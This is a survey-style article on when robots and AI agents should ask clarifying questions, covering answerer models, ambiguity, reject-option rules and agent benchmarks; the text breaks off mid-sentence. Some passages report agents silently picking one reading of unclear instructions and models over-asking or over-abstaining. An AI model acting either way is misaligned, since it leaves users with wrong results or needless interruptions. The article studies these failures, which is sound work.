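# Asking for clarification because the task is ambiguous, without modelling the person asked

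## The decision to ask, and what can be known about the person asked

A clarification request is a question that a robot or software agent asks a person when an instruction allows more than one course of action. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have built many methods for deciding when an agent should ask. A good number of these methods use only the agent's uncertainty about the task. The agent asks if it is unsure enough, and the designers assume it will get a correct answer. But the person may not know the answer, may get it wrong, or may be busy or out of the room. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs to estimate these possibilities before it asks, or can decide well enough from the task alone.

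Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and two bowls stand on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a robot that asks whenever more than one option passes a statistical test. The instruction fits both bowls. The speaker probably means the plastic one, since metal is known to be unsafe in microwaves, but there may be soup in the metal one and the speaker may not have thought about the material. A wrong guess could damage the microwave or start a fire, and a one-word reply would prevent it. The answerer is the person who receives the robot's question. This is often whoever gave the instruction, but a flatmate at the table might know just as well which bowl was meant.

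### Four decisions

The robot has to decide whether to ask, what to ask, whom to ask and when. A single rule often covers several of these decisions, which makes it hard to see what each one depends on.

The trigger is the rule that determines whether the robot asks or acts. A simple trigger makes the robot ask when its confidence in its best guess falls below a threshold. Sometimes there are other options besides asking and guessing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several software agents that share one busy person. Each agent can also search old records for the missing detail or do work that does not depend on it. The kitchen robot could likewise check whether one of the bowls is empty, or clear a space in the microwave first.

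The wording of the question also matters. "Could you tell me more?" will probably get the reply "I'd like my soup heated", which doesn't resolve the ambiguity, while "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" asks for the missing information directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) makes this point about language models, arguing that good timing is not enough if the question fails to draw out the information that resolves the ambiguity. A question can also ask for the right information and still fail because the person cannot supply it. Few people, for example, could tell the robot what temperature the plastic tolerates. *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes up this problem for programming assistants.

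Many methods involve only one person, so there is no choice of whom to ask. With two flatmates, the choice matters a good deal, and information about the bowls doesn't help the robot make it. Timing matters too. A question asked during a phone call may go unanswered, and one asked after the microwave has started comes too late. In the setting Wang and colleagues describe, a question can wait in a queue while the agent keeps working, and the agent withdraws it if the answer turns up elsewhere.

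These decisions depend on one another. If the only person at home has just arrived and has never seen either bowl, the robot may do better not to ask, however unsure it is.

### How unsure the robot is

Most triggers start from a probability for each possible reading of the instruction. For example, the robot might give the plastic bowl 0.8 and the metal bowl 0.2. In robot planning, this set of probabilities is called a belief. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) defines a belief as a probability for every state the world might be in, given everything the robot has done and observed so far. Here the hidden part of the state is what the speaker meant. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each new observation, including a person's reply.

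A confidence of 0.8 is of little use unless the robot is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If the robot gives its best guess 0.8 on a hundred occasions and is right on about 80 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. If it is right on only 55, it is overconfident, and a trigger that lets it act above 0.75 will let through far too many mistakes. But calibration is measured over many guesses, so even a calibrated robot may not be able to tell which instructions are unclear. For example, a robot that always gave 0.5 when choosing between two bowls, and was right half the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for clear and unclear instructions.

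Entropy summarizes the robot's belief as one number, measured in bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each reading. Two equally likely bowls give 1 bit, the amount that one reliable yes-or-no answer can remove. At probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is about 0.72 bits, and it is zero when the robot is certain. Entropy does not depend on the stakes, so it stays at 0.72 bits whether the wrong bowl would start a fire or leave the soup cold.

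It does not take the answerer into account either. All three ideas describe how the task looks to the robot, and a designer could compute every number above even if no one were in the house.

### Two ways of modelling a person

In one sense the robot already has a model of a person. The 0.8 it assigns to the plastic bowl is a guess about what the speaker wants, and every method for handling an ambiguous instruction needs such a guess because the instruction leaves what the speaker wants unclear.

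An answerer model is any estimate the agent holds of the knowledge, reliability, availability or patience of the person it might ask. Reliability is the probability that an answer, once given, is correct, and availability is the probability that the person responds at all. A closely related quantity is the cost of asking, a penalty for interrupting the person, measured in the same units as the penalty for a mistake.

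Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, put both kinds of model into one formula and keep them apart. They study a system that learns what people value by asking "teachers" which of two items is better. All the teachers share one hidden utility function U, which says how good each item really is. Each teacher also has a rationality parameter β and a price per question. Applied to the bowls, the chance that a teacher picks plastic over metal is

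P(plastic) = exp(β·U(plastic)) / [exp(β·U(plastic)) + exp(β·U(metal))].

If plastic is better by one unit of utility, a teacher with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 1 picks plastic about 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time. The utilities represent what people want, and β represents how far to trust a particular person's answer.

The two are hard to separate in practice. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the plastic bowl, asks, and hears "the metal one". If it treats answers as infallible, its probability for plastic drops to zero. If it assumes the answerer is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers that probability only to 0.5, leaving the robot less certain than before it asked, because the reply could have come from someone who wants the metal bowl or from someone who misspoke. The robot's assumption about the answerer therefore affects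 both whether it asks and how it interprets the reply.

Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers who argue for more work on systems that do not model people, use "human models" for both models of human preferences and models of other human thought and behaviour. A robot facing two bowls has to guess what the speaker wants, but it could do without an estimate of how well the speaker answers questions.

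### Five levels of answerer model

Models of the person asked fall roughly into five levels, from no model to a continuously updated estimate of one person's current situation.

At level one, the robot stops when it finds two bowls and cannot choose between them. Its program doesn't refer to anyone who might help, although someone may well come over to see why the microwave isn't running. Stopping in this way is called abstention, and it requires only information about the task.

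At level two, the robot treats the person as a perfect answerer. It asks "plastic or metal?" and does whatever it hears. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists the usual assumptions about the answerer in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label: the answerer is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and is insensitive to cost. Ren and colleagues likewise assume for their experiments that the person "faithfully provides help", picking the right option if the robot has listed it and halting the robot if not. Such a design contains a very strong model of the person, with reliability and availability both fixed at 100%, although it is easily mistaken for a design with no model.

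A designer who doubts this can assume less optimistic numbers and apply them to everybody, which is level three. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) does this for a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. Its simulated answerer is correct with probability 0.80, unhelpful ("hard to say from here") with probability 0.15 and wrong with probability 0.05. The penalty is 1 for a correct repair, 3 for a question and 11 for a wrong repair, made up of 10 for the error and 1 for the correct repair that must follow.

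The same penalties apply in the kitchen example. If the robot assigns the plastic bowl a probability of 0.65, acting at once has an average penalty of 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 11 = 4.5. With a perfect answerer, asking has a penalty of 3 for the question and 1 for the right move, or 4 in total, so the robot should ask. With Pathak and Krishna's answerer, the average penalty for asking is 3 for the question, plus 0.80 × 1 for correct replies, 0.15 × 4.5 for unhelpful replies that leave the robot where it started, and 0.05 × 11 for wrong replies. The total is about 5.0, so the robot should act. Only the assumption about the person differs between the two calculations, and it changes the decision. Higher stakes can remove this effect. If the wrong bowl ruined the microwave and putting it right carried a penalty of 100, the robot should ask in either case.

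A model can use constants for some of a person's properties and not others. Wang and colleagues give their shared person a fixed chance of being available in each period, a fixed charge for each notification and another for each answer, but they assume the answers are correct. Their model is therefore at level three for availability and level two for reliability. *Asking What Matters* is also at level three, because it looks for features of questions that typical users can answer and does not estimate each user's expertise.

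Level four gives each person separate numbers. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) does this for a robot that gets lost in an office building and can ask the occupants where it is. Each occupant has an availability, an accuracy (the same as reliability) and a cost of asking. The robot learns availability and accuracy as it works, from whether and how people reply, while the costs are known in advance. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* models similar "reluctant, fallible, cost-varying" answerers for the labelling problem.

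Suppose the robot in the kitchen can ask Ana, who answers nine times in ten and is right in 60% of her answers, or Ben, who answers six times in ten and is right in 95% of his. The chance of getting a correct answer is almost the same, 0.54 from Ana and 0.57 from Ben, but the chance of getting a wrong one is 0.36 from Ana and 0.03 from Ben. The robot should ask Ben if a wrong answer, such as one that leads it to put a metal bowl in the microwave, would be worse than no answer. Rosenthal and colleagues also give no penalty for an unanswered question, because they assume it bothered nobody, so a robot loses little by trying people who are seldom there.

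Level five also considers the person's current situation, since Ben may be the better source in general but be on the phone when the robot needs help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) distinguish a person's lasting helpfulness, which the robot infers from past encounters, from how busy that person is now and how often the robot has asked them recently. With such a model, the robot might wait for Ben's call to end, or go to Ana if the soup is urgent. It might also ask a newcomer partly to find out how helpful they are.

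Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, take a different approach to deciding when to ask. Their robot explores tunnels under a remote operator and learns to predict whether help given now would be followed by progress, based on the operator's past interventions and the robot's own situation. It does not predict how willing the operator is to help. That places the method near level five, though unlike Nanavati and colleagues' method, it does not keep a profile of each named person.

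Designers have reasons to stay at the lower levels. A simpler system has fewer estimates to get wrong and needs less personal data, which matters because the European Union's data protection regulation counts automated prediction of a person's reliability, behaviour or location as profiling (Chapter I, *General provisions*). Kumar and Garrabrant add the safety concern that a system with an accurate model of people is close in design to one that manipulates them. Rosenthal and colleagues counter that a robot that depends on the people around it without modelling them may fail at its task because it takes a route where nobody is available or where the help is inaccurate.

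## Task ambiguity and how it differs from not knowing

A task is ambiguous if the instruction and the situation allow more than one reading and those readings call for different actions. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if two bowls stand on the counter and the requester would accept only one of them. The instruction is clear if there is only one bowl, or if the requester has just told the robot to pour soup into the plastic one.

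*AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions for testing robots, uses a broader definition: an instruction is ambiguous if, given the objects in the room, at least one step of the plan allows several choices. Read literally, that includes choices nobody cares about, such as which of two identical cups to use. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, avoid this by taking into account what the requester would accept. Let H be the set of solutions that meet the stated requirements, and H* the set the requester would accept. The task is ambiguous if H contains all of H* and at least one other solution, written H ⊃ H*. For the two bowls, H is {plastic, metal} and H* is probably {plastic}. If either bowl would do, the sets are equal and the robot doesn't need to ask. The robot can work out H from the task but has to guess H*.

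Ambiguity is also different from uncertainty. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a language model may spread its probability over many solutions to a clear problem because the problem is too hard for it. So a designer can't tell from entropy alone what sort of doubt the robot has. One bit of entropy could mean that the requester didn't say which bowl, or that the requester said "the plastic one" and the robot can't tell plastic from metal.

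### Missing facts, views and skills

An agent is ignorant if the instruction is clear but the agent lacks a fact or a skill. A missing fact can be hard to tell apart from an ambiguous instruction. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe a robot arm that is told to "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". They treat this as ambiguous, and half of the 60 ambiguous instructions in their simulation mention the user's dominant or non-dominant hand. But the instruction has only one reading. H and H* both contain a single hole, and the robot doesn't know whether the speaker is left-handed. The speaker knows this, and a friend who has seen them write might know it too.

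Sometimes the robot could find the missing information by looking. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, separate incomplete observation, where the answer is in the room but outside the camera's view, from ambiguity about intent, where the robot has seen enough and still can't tell what the user prefers. The missing information may also require another sense. In Pathak and Krishna's study of a failing robot, some causes show up in force data and not in images. When a user asks for "the medicine" and two boxes have their labels turned away, the robot can't tell which kind of uncertainty it has until it looks. If one box turns out to hold sweets, the request was clear all along, but if both hold medicine, the robot has to ask, and it can now ask about them by name.

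Liu and Yang tested four methods once each in nine tabletop scenarios. In three scenarios where moving the camera revealed the distinguishing detail, two methods that kept the camera still also found the right object by asking the user. But when the requested object was outside the initial view, a robot that could only ask about visible objects never found it. Nine scenarios are too few to estimate success rates, but they illustrate why asking is a poor substitute for looking when the right object isn't among those the robot can ask about.

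A lack of skill can hide an ambiguity. Suppose someone says "put the block in a hole", meaning the left-hand one, and the robot has only learned to reach the right-hand one. All its plans agree, so a trigger based on disagreement between plans won't fire. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, ranks disambiguation abilities in tiers and puts detecting missing information above checking whether the agent's body, sensors and actions allow the task. That order works for a robot with no arm, but not here, because whether this robot can do the task depends on which hole the person meant.

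### What the requester can settle

If the only doubt is what the requester meant, the requester can usually settle it, so a designer can assume the requester knows the answer, even without any record of that person. This assumption covers only what the requester knows, since they may still be on the phone or mishear the question.

Now suppose the requester asks for the dairy-free soup, and the robot finds two unlabelled soups in the fridge. The instruction is clear, but the robot doesn't know which soup is dairy-free, and the requester may not know either if Ana did the cooking. The robot needs some estimate of who knows what, even if it's only a rule such as "ask whoever cooked".

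The presumption is weaker for requesters who haven't made up their minds. One of Yuan and colleagues' ambiguous instructions is "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable". Taken literally, the instruction allows either bin, so the robot doesn't need to ask. But the bins are marked "clean" and "dirty", and someone who said "any" without noticing the labels might start to care only when the robot points them out, in which case H* wasn't settled until the robot asked.

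Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that the person asked can always answer truthfully. They acknowledge that people make mistakes or say "I don't know", but treat this as random noise and leave it out of the model. It probably isn't random when the requester is undecided, since people are more likely to be stuck on details they had never considered. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AM-BENCH* that users may lack the time or the domain knowledge to specify a task fully. If someone left out a detail because they lacked the knowledge, the omission is some evidence that they can't supply it.

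If the robot asks a flatmate which bowl the requester meant, the flatmate can only guess, perhaps no better than the robot can. But Ana is a better source on the soup than the requester is. So the kind of doubt helps decide whom to ask, even without a profile of anyone. Questions about intent go to the requester, and questions of fact go to whoever was in a position to find out. Permission complicates this, because the person who tells a software agent to fetch a file may know exactly which file they mean but have no authority to grant access to it.

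### Ambiguity relative to what a model knows

So far this section has treated ambiguity as a property of the instruction and the situation. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that a language model deciding how to respond should also consider which readings it can act on. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. One model may know both answers, while another knows only the second.

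World ambiguity is the size of W(x), the set of correct answers to question x. Model ambiguity is the size of M(x), the subset of W(x) to which a particular model gives more than negligible probability. The model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask which reading the user intends if it contains two or more.

A model has no direct access to M(x), since it can't check its own answers against the truth. Tang and colleagues estimate the set with a method called CircleClar, which goes from an answer to a clarified question and back:

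1. The model lists all plausible answers to the original question, six times over, and the method merges the lists.
2. For each candidate, the model writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
3. The model answers the specific question ten times. The candidate stays if it is the most frequent answer and comes back at least 60% of the time.

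A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must be correct for the original question. Clarifications that lead to the same answer count as the same. Under these conditions, every correct answer matches exactly one class of clarifications, so a candidate that fails the round trip between answer and clarification is suspect.

Tang and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous trivia questions, a cleaned-up set of 100, and 96 ambiguous database requests. They scored the recovered answer sets by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers. CircleClar scored best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the cleaned-up questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.1 with CircleClar and 63.9 with the best competing method. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 68.9 with CircleClar and 77.9 with the same competing method, although the researchers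 had tuned that method's threshold for each model and dataset. In most settings, CircleClar was also best at choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. Simply stating the rule in the prompt gave little consistent improvement, so the gain seems to come from building the set of answers first.

The rule sensibly avoids asking which film the user means when the model can answer for only one of them. But if the model can answer only for the 2016 film, it will say "Scarlett Johansson" to someone thinking of the 1967 one, and the mistake may go unnoticed. It would be better to specify which film the answer refers to. CircleClar also can't catch an error that a model repeats consistently, and it leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer.

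The decision to ask now depends on the agent's knowledge as well as the task, but still not on any model of the person asked. The method assumes the user knows which film they mean, but someone copying the question from a quiz card might not.

### Separating intent from ability

Yuan and colleagues study cases where a robot recognizes a possible meaning of an instruction but can't act on it. Their robot samples ten possible movements from its control program, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then picks the description that best fits the instruction. It can also pick "none of the above" if no movement would do what the user asked.

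Asked directly, the vision-language model tends to be overconfident. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, it favours that hole and overlooks the possibility that the user is left-handed. The researchers therefore split the judgement in two:

P(y | ℓ, L) = Σ_θ P(y | ℓ, θ) · P(θ | L)

Here L is the instruction, ℓ represents the described results, y is one of the options, and θ is a possible user intention. The first factor is the probability that option y is the right one if the user has intention θ, and the second is the probability of that intention given the instruction.

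Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the user means the right-hand hole and a 30% chance that they mean the left, and all ten of the robot's movements go to the right-hand hole. If the user means right, the movement gets 0.95 and "none of the above" gets 0.05. If the user means left, the numbers swap. The movement's total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and "none of the above" gets the remaining 0.32. Most of that 0.32 comes from the chance that the user means the left-hand hole, which the robot lacks the skill to reach.

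Conformal prediction then sets the cut-off for which options stay. This method uses past examples to build sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls and show it what to do. In the example, both options might stay, so the robot would ask which hole. If the user replied "left", it would request a demonstration.

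The split improved the balance between asking too much and too little. Across two tasks with a real robot arm and one in simulation, the method reached its target of 85% coverage while limiting the number of questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step about ambiguity often led it to ask in nearly 100% of cases, including clear ones. When the real arm was given an ambiguous instruction to put a cup in a bin, the control program alone succeeded in 35% of 20 trials, an uncalibrated version of the method in 50%, and the calibrated version with questions in 65%. Learning from demonstrations raised the calibrated version's success rate to 80%.

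People also had to take over less often. In the cup task they intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its control program gave conflicting outputs. In the simulation the figures were about 6%, 20% and 27%. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as a single step, so these percentages depend partly on how little effort they assumed a question takes.

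Two design choices affect how far the results generalize. First, the method tries to keep every acceptable option in the set, where Ren and colleagues needed only one, so the robot will ask about "any bin" even if the user doesn't mind which. Second, the method rewrites the instruction using the user's answer and works from the new version. A mistaken answer therefore replaces the original instruction, and the formula doesn't account for this.

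### Whether agents notice

Both of these methods explicitly prompt a model to look for other readings. Nobody does this in ordinary use, and an agent that doesn't notice a second reading won't consider whom to ask. If it notices the ambiguity in a quarter of ambiguous instructions, even a perfect answerer can help with only that quarter.

A model's ability to recognize ambiguity when asked to look for it is a poor guide to whether it will raise it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that language models can often identify a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, yet almost always answer when asked the same question directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, the most common failure in single-turn settings was to silently assume one reading,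 such as taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Training helps a good deal. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases overall.

Huang and colleagues tested how agents handle unclear or incomplete instructions in longer tasks. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of the task's rules.

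Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when they had complete instructions. Nobody answered the agents' requests for clarification, so the researchers also estimated how often agents would have succeeded if they had received answers. To do this, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions.

| Gap in the instructions | Success | Estimated success with answers |
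|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates assume a perfect answerer and still fall far short of 76.5%, mainly because the agents rarely asked. One harness produced questions in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, and the other three in 8.5% to 10.7%. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks missing a constraint but kept to the rules in only 4.7%. This is partly because they failed to notice the omission and partly because of the test itself, since a request that never mentions a prohibition gives an agent little reason to ask about one.

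An agent could do better on such tests by asking about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by testing tasks in pairs. The agent should act on the clear version of each task, and refuse or ask on a version with a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. It scores only if it gets both right. Over 263 pairs, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models handled 80.6% of the clear versions correctly, but only 59.1% of the versions where they should have refused or asked.

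The models were better at noticing missing or failing tools, where the average score was 61%, than gaps and conflicts in information, where it was 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% when it lacked a necessary tool, 69.4% when the instruction lacked a detail, and 33.3% when the requested action was ambiguous. A model can easily see from its list of tools that one is missing, but an ambiguous request often looks complete once the model has settled on one reading.

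Noticing late can be almost as bad as not noticing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value by supplying the missing information themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. Their more than 6,000 runs covered four models and 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

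On short tasks with software tools, agents succeeded in 40% of cases when they never learned the missing goal and 80% when they had full instructions. Success was 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of the steps, 50% after 30%, and 39% after 70%. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly, but agents that received it after 90% of the steps succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 33% for agents that never received it. In code repair, learning the goal after 90% of the steps still gave 71% success, compared with 46% without it, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

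They also let three models released in 2025 ask questions at any point during simulated office work, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the short tool tasks, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value by then.

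## Stopping or asking when confidence is too low

An unsure agent's simplest option is to stop, which requires a safe way to stop but no model of the person asked. The standard rule comes from Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input.

### Chow's rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of Chow's rule, in which the system finds the option with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining.

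The same comparison tells the kitchen robot when to ask. As before, a right action costs 1, a wrong one costs 11, and a question costs 3. If the robot gives its best guess probability p, acting has an expected cost of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

Asking a perfect answerer carries a total penalty of 4. The robot should ask when p is below 0.7, because the penalty for not asking, 11 − 10p, is then more than 4.

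*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in a simpler form. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for abstaining, a model should abstain when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c. In the kitchen, the penalty is 10 for a mistake and 3 for a question, so c is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7 again. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If the penalty for a mistake were 100, the threshold would be 0.97. If the penalties were 10 for a mistake and 6 for a question, it would be 0.4, and the robot would never ask about two bowls because its best guess always has a probability of at least 0.5.

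This calculation already depends on a person in two ways. The 3 is an estimate of how much the interruption bothers someone, and the total of 4 assumes that the person answers correctly. Unreliable answers move the threshold, as a later section explains. If the robot can only stop, the penalty for cold soup replaces the 4, and the rule works even when nobody is home.

Franc and colleagues point out that the penalty for abstaining can be hard to set, for example when it is in different units from the penalty for a mistake. A designer can instead cap the error rate for the cases where the system acts and let it act as often as that allows, or fix how often it must act and minimize its errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, with a threshold on the expected penalty. A designer who sets only an error rate therefore still sets an implicit penalty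 for asking. If the target leads to a confidence threshold of 0.9, the robot behaves as if a question had a penalty of 1 and a mistake had a penalty of 10, whether or not anyone thought about the person's time.

A single confidence threshold is also correct only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose someone tells the robot to throw out "the soup", and the fridge holds a tinned soup and one that Ana spent the afternoon making. Throwing out the right soup costs 1, wrongly throwing out the tinned soup costs 11, and wrongly throwing out Ana's costs 101. Asking costs 4. If the robot is 80% sure that the speaker means the tinned soup, throwing it out has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3, so it should act. If it is 80% sure that the speaker means Ana's, the expected cost is 21 for throwing out Ana's and 9 for throwing out the tinned one. Both are above 4, so it should ask, although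 it is just as confident as before.

### Where the probabilities come from

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the robot reports a 0.8 probability of being right but is right only 55% of the time, it will act at an average loss of 5.5 when asking would have limited the loss to 4. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

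A more direct remedy is to calibrate the agent's confidence first. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does this for an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and withholding an answer to an answerable question scores 0. The agent should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.91 when λ is 10.

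Telling a language model the threshold works less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the stated threshold was 10%. It seems safer to compare the costs in code outside the model.

An agent can also apply the rule repeatedly as it works. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a language model stops partway through an answer if the expected reward for continuing falls below a fixed reward for stopping. Gulati and colleagues found that the answer to a clarifying question can lose most of its value as a long task proceeds, so fixed values are less suitable for deciding when to ask.

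### Stopping without anyone to ask

An agent in a new environment may have no reliable probabilities. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study how such an agent can learn without help. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation, described by n numbers, and chooses between stopping and following a policy it already has. Stopping always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

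The agent is given that the policy works in the most familiar situation, at the origin, and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not making the better choice every time. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average loss per round approaches zero.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If extreme situations are common enough for the average distance from the origin to be infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They then prove that if every situation lies at distance T from the origin, no method, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero. The agent can't tell without trying whether acting earns 1 every time, in which case never acting means missing out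 on T, or is disastrous, in which case a single attempt loses about LT.

Their algorithm avoids this problem by acting only within a distance of ln T from the origin. It divides this region into small cells and acts in each cell unless the results there show, with high confidence, that acting does harm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) plus T times the probability that a situation falls outside the region. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round approaches zero, even though the algorithm asks no questions.

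This result assumes that stopping is harmless. In the proof, the agent loses at most 1 in each round when it stops outside the trusted region, because acting could have earned at most 1 and stopping earns 0. Liaw and Plaut give self-driving cars and surgical assistance as motivating cases, but a car that stops in a fast lane or a surgical robot that stops mid-incision may do serious harm. If stopping always did the same known amount of harm, a designer could measure all rewards relative to that level and keep the theorem with larger constants. If the harm from stopping could also grow without limit in unfamiliar situations, this step of the proof would fail, and neither stopping nor acting would be the cautious choice.

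In such a case, it is sensible to follow Chow's rule, which means not stopping. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to "take the exit" just before the road splits into two exits. The right exit has a loss of 1, the wrong one has a loss of 11 because of the detour, and stopping in the lane has a loss of 1,000. Even if the car gives each exit a probability of 0.5, guessing has an expected loss of only 6. Asking has a loss of 4, so it is better still, but only if the passenger answers before the split.

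### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that can return "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. At each step an adversary picks an input, and the learner either predicts the output to within a margin ε or returns "I don't know" and then sees the output. The probability of any inaccurate prediction during the whole run must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" responses must be limited.

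One of their examples is a bar with a group of regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With ten regulars, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs. For each group of guests, the learner checks what every remaining pair would predict. If they all agree, it makes that prediction. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes whether a fight breaks out, and rules out every pair that gave the wrong prediction. Each "I don't know" removes at least one pair, so the learner can output it at most 89 times. In general, the limit is one less than the number of hypotheses. A learner that memorized the result for each group separately might output "I don't know" 1,024 times, once for each possible group.

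The owner of the bar waits to see what happens instead of asking anyone. Li and colleagues developed the framework mainly for agents that explore by trying things out, so "I don't know" can mean "try it and see". A person is needed only when trying is too dangerous or the outcome wouldn't reveal the answer.

Noise makes learning much slower. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads, the learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses. With a margin ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 5%, that is 185 tosses, compared with a single observation if it could see the probability directly. After those tosses, the learner stops outputting "I don't know", even if the coin is fair and the next toss is unpredictable. Similarly, a robot that had learned that people mean the plastic bowl half the time would have nothing left to learn under this framework, but it still couldn't predict which bowl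 the current speaker meant. It would need a rule like Chow's to decide when to ask.

Forbidding mistakes can also make the learner say "I don't know" very often. Suppose it has to work out which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold for an outcome to occur. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li and colleagues show that one that may not guess can need a number of "I don't know"s that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know"s. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may do some of both. The original framework also covers only cases where the learner can represent the true environment exactly, a limitation that *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) addresses.

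### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a mentor, who chooses the action when the agent asks. The mentor can be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent considers a countable list of possible worlds, which must include the real one, and updates the probability of each as it learns. What happens next in these worlds may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the method does not require any situation to recur.

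To choose a plan, the agent adds worlds to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 0.95. It then picks the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those worlds. The closer β is to 1, the more worlds the agent considers and the more pessimistic it is.

The agent decides whether to ask as follows:

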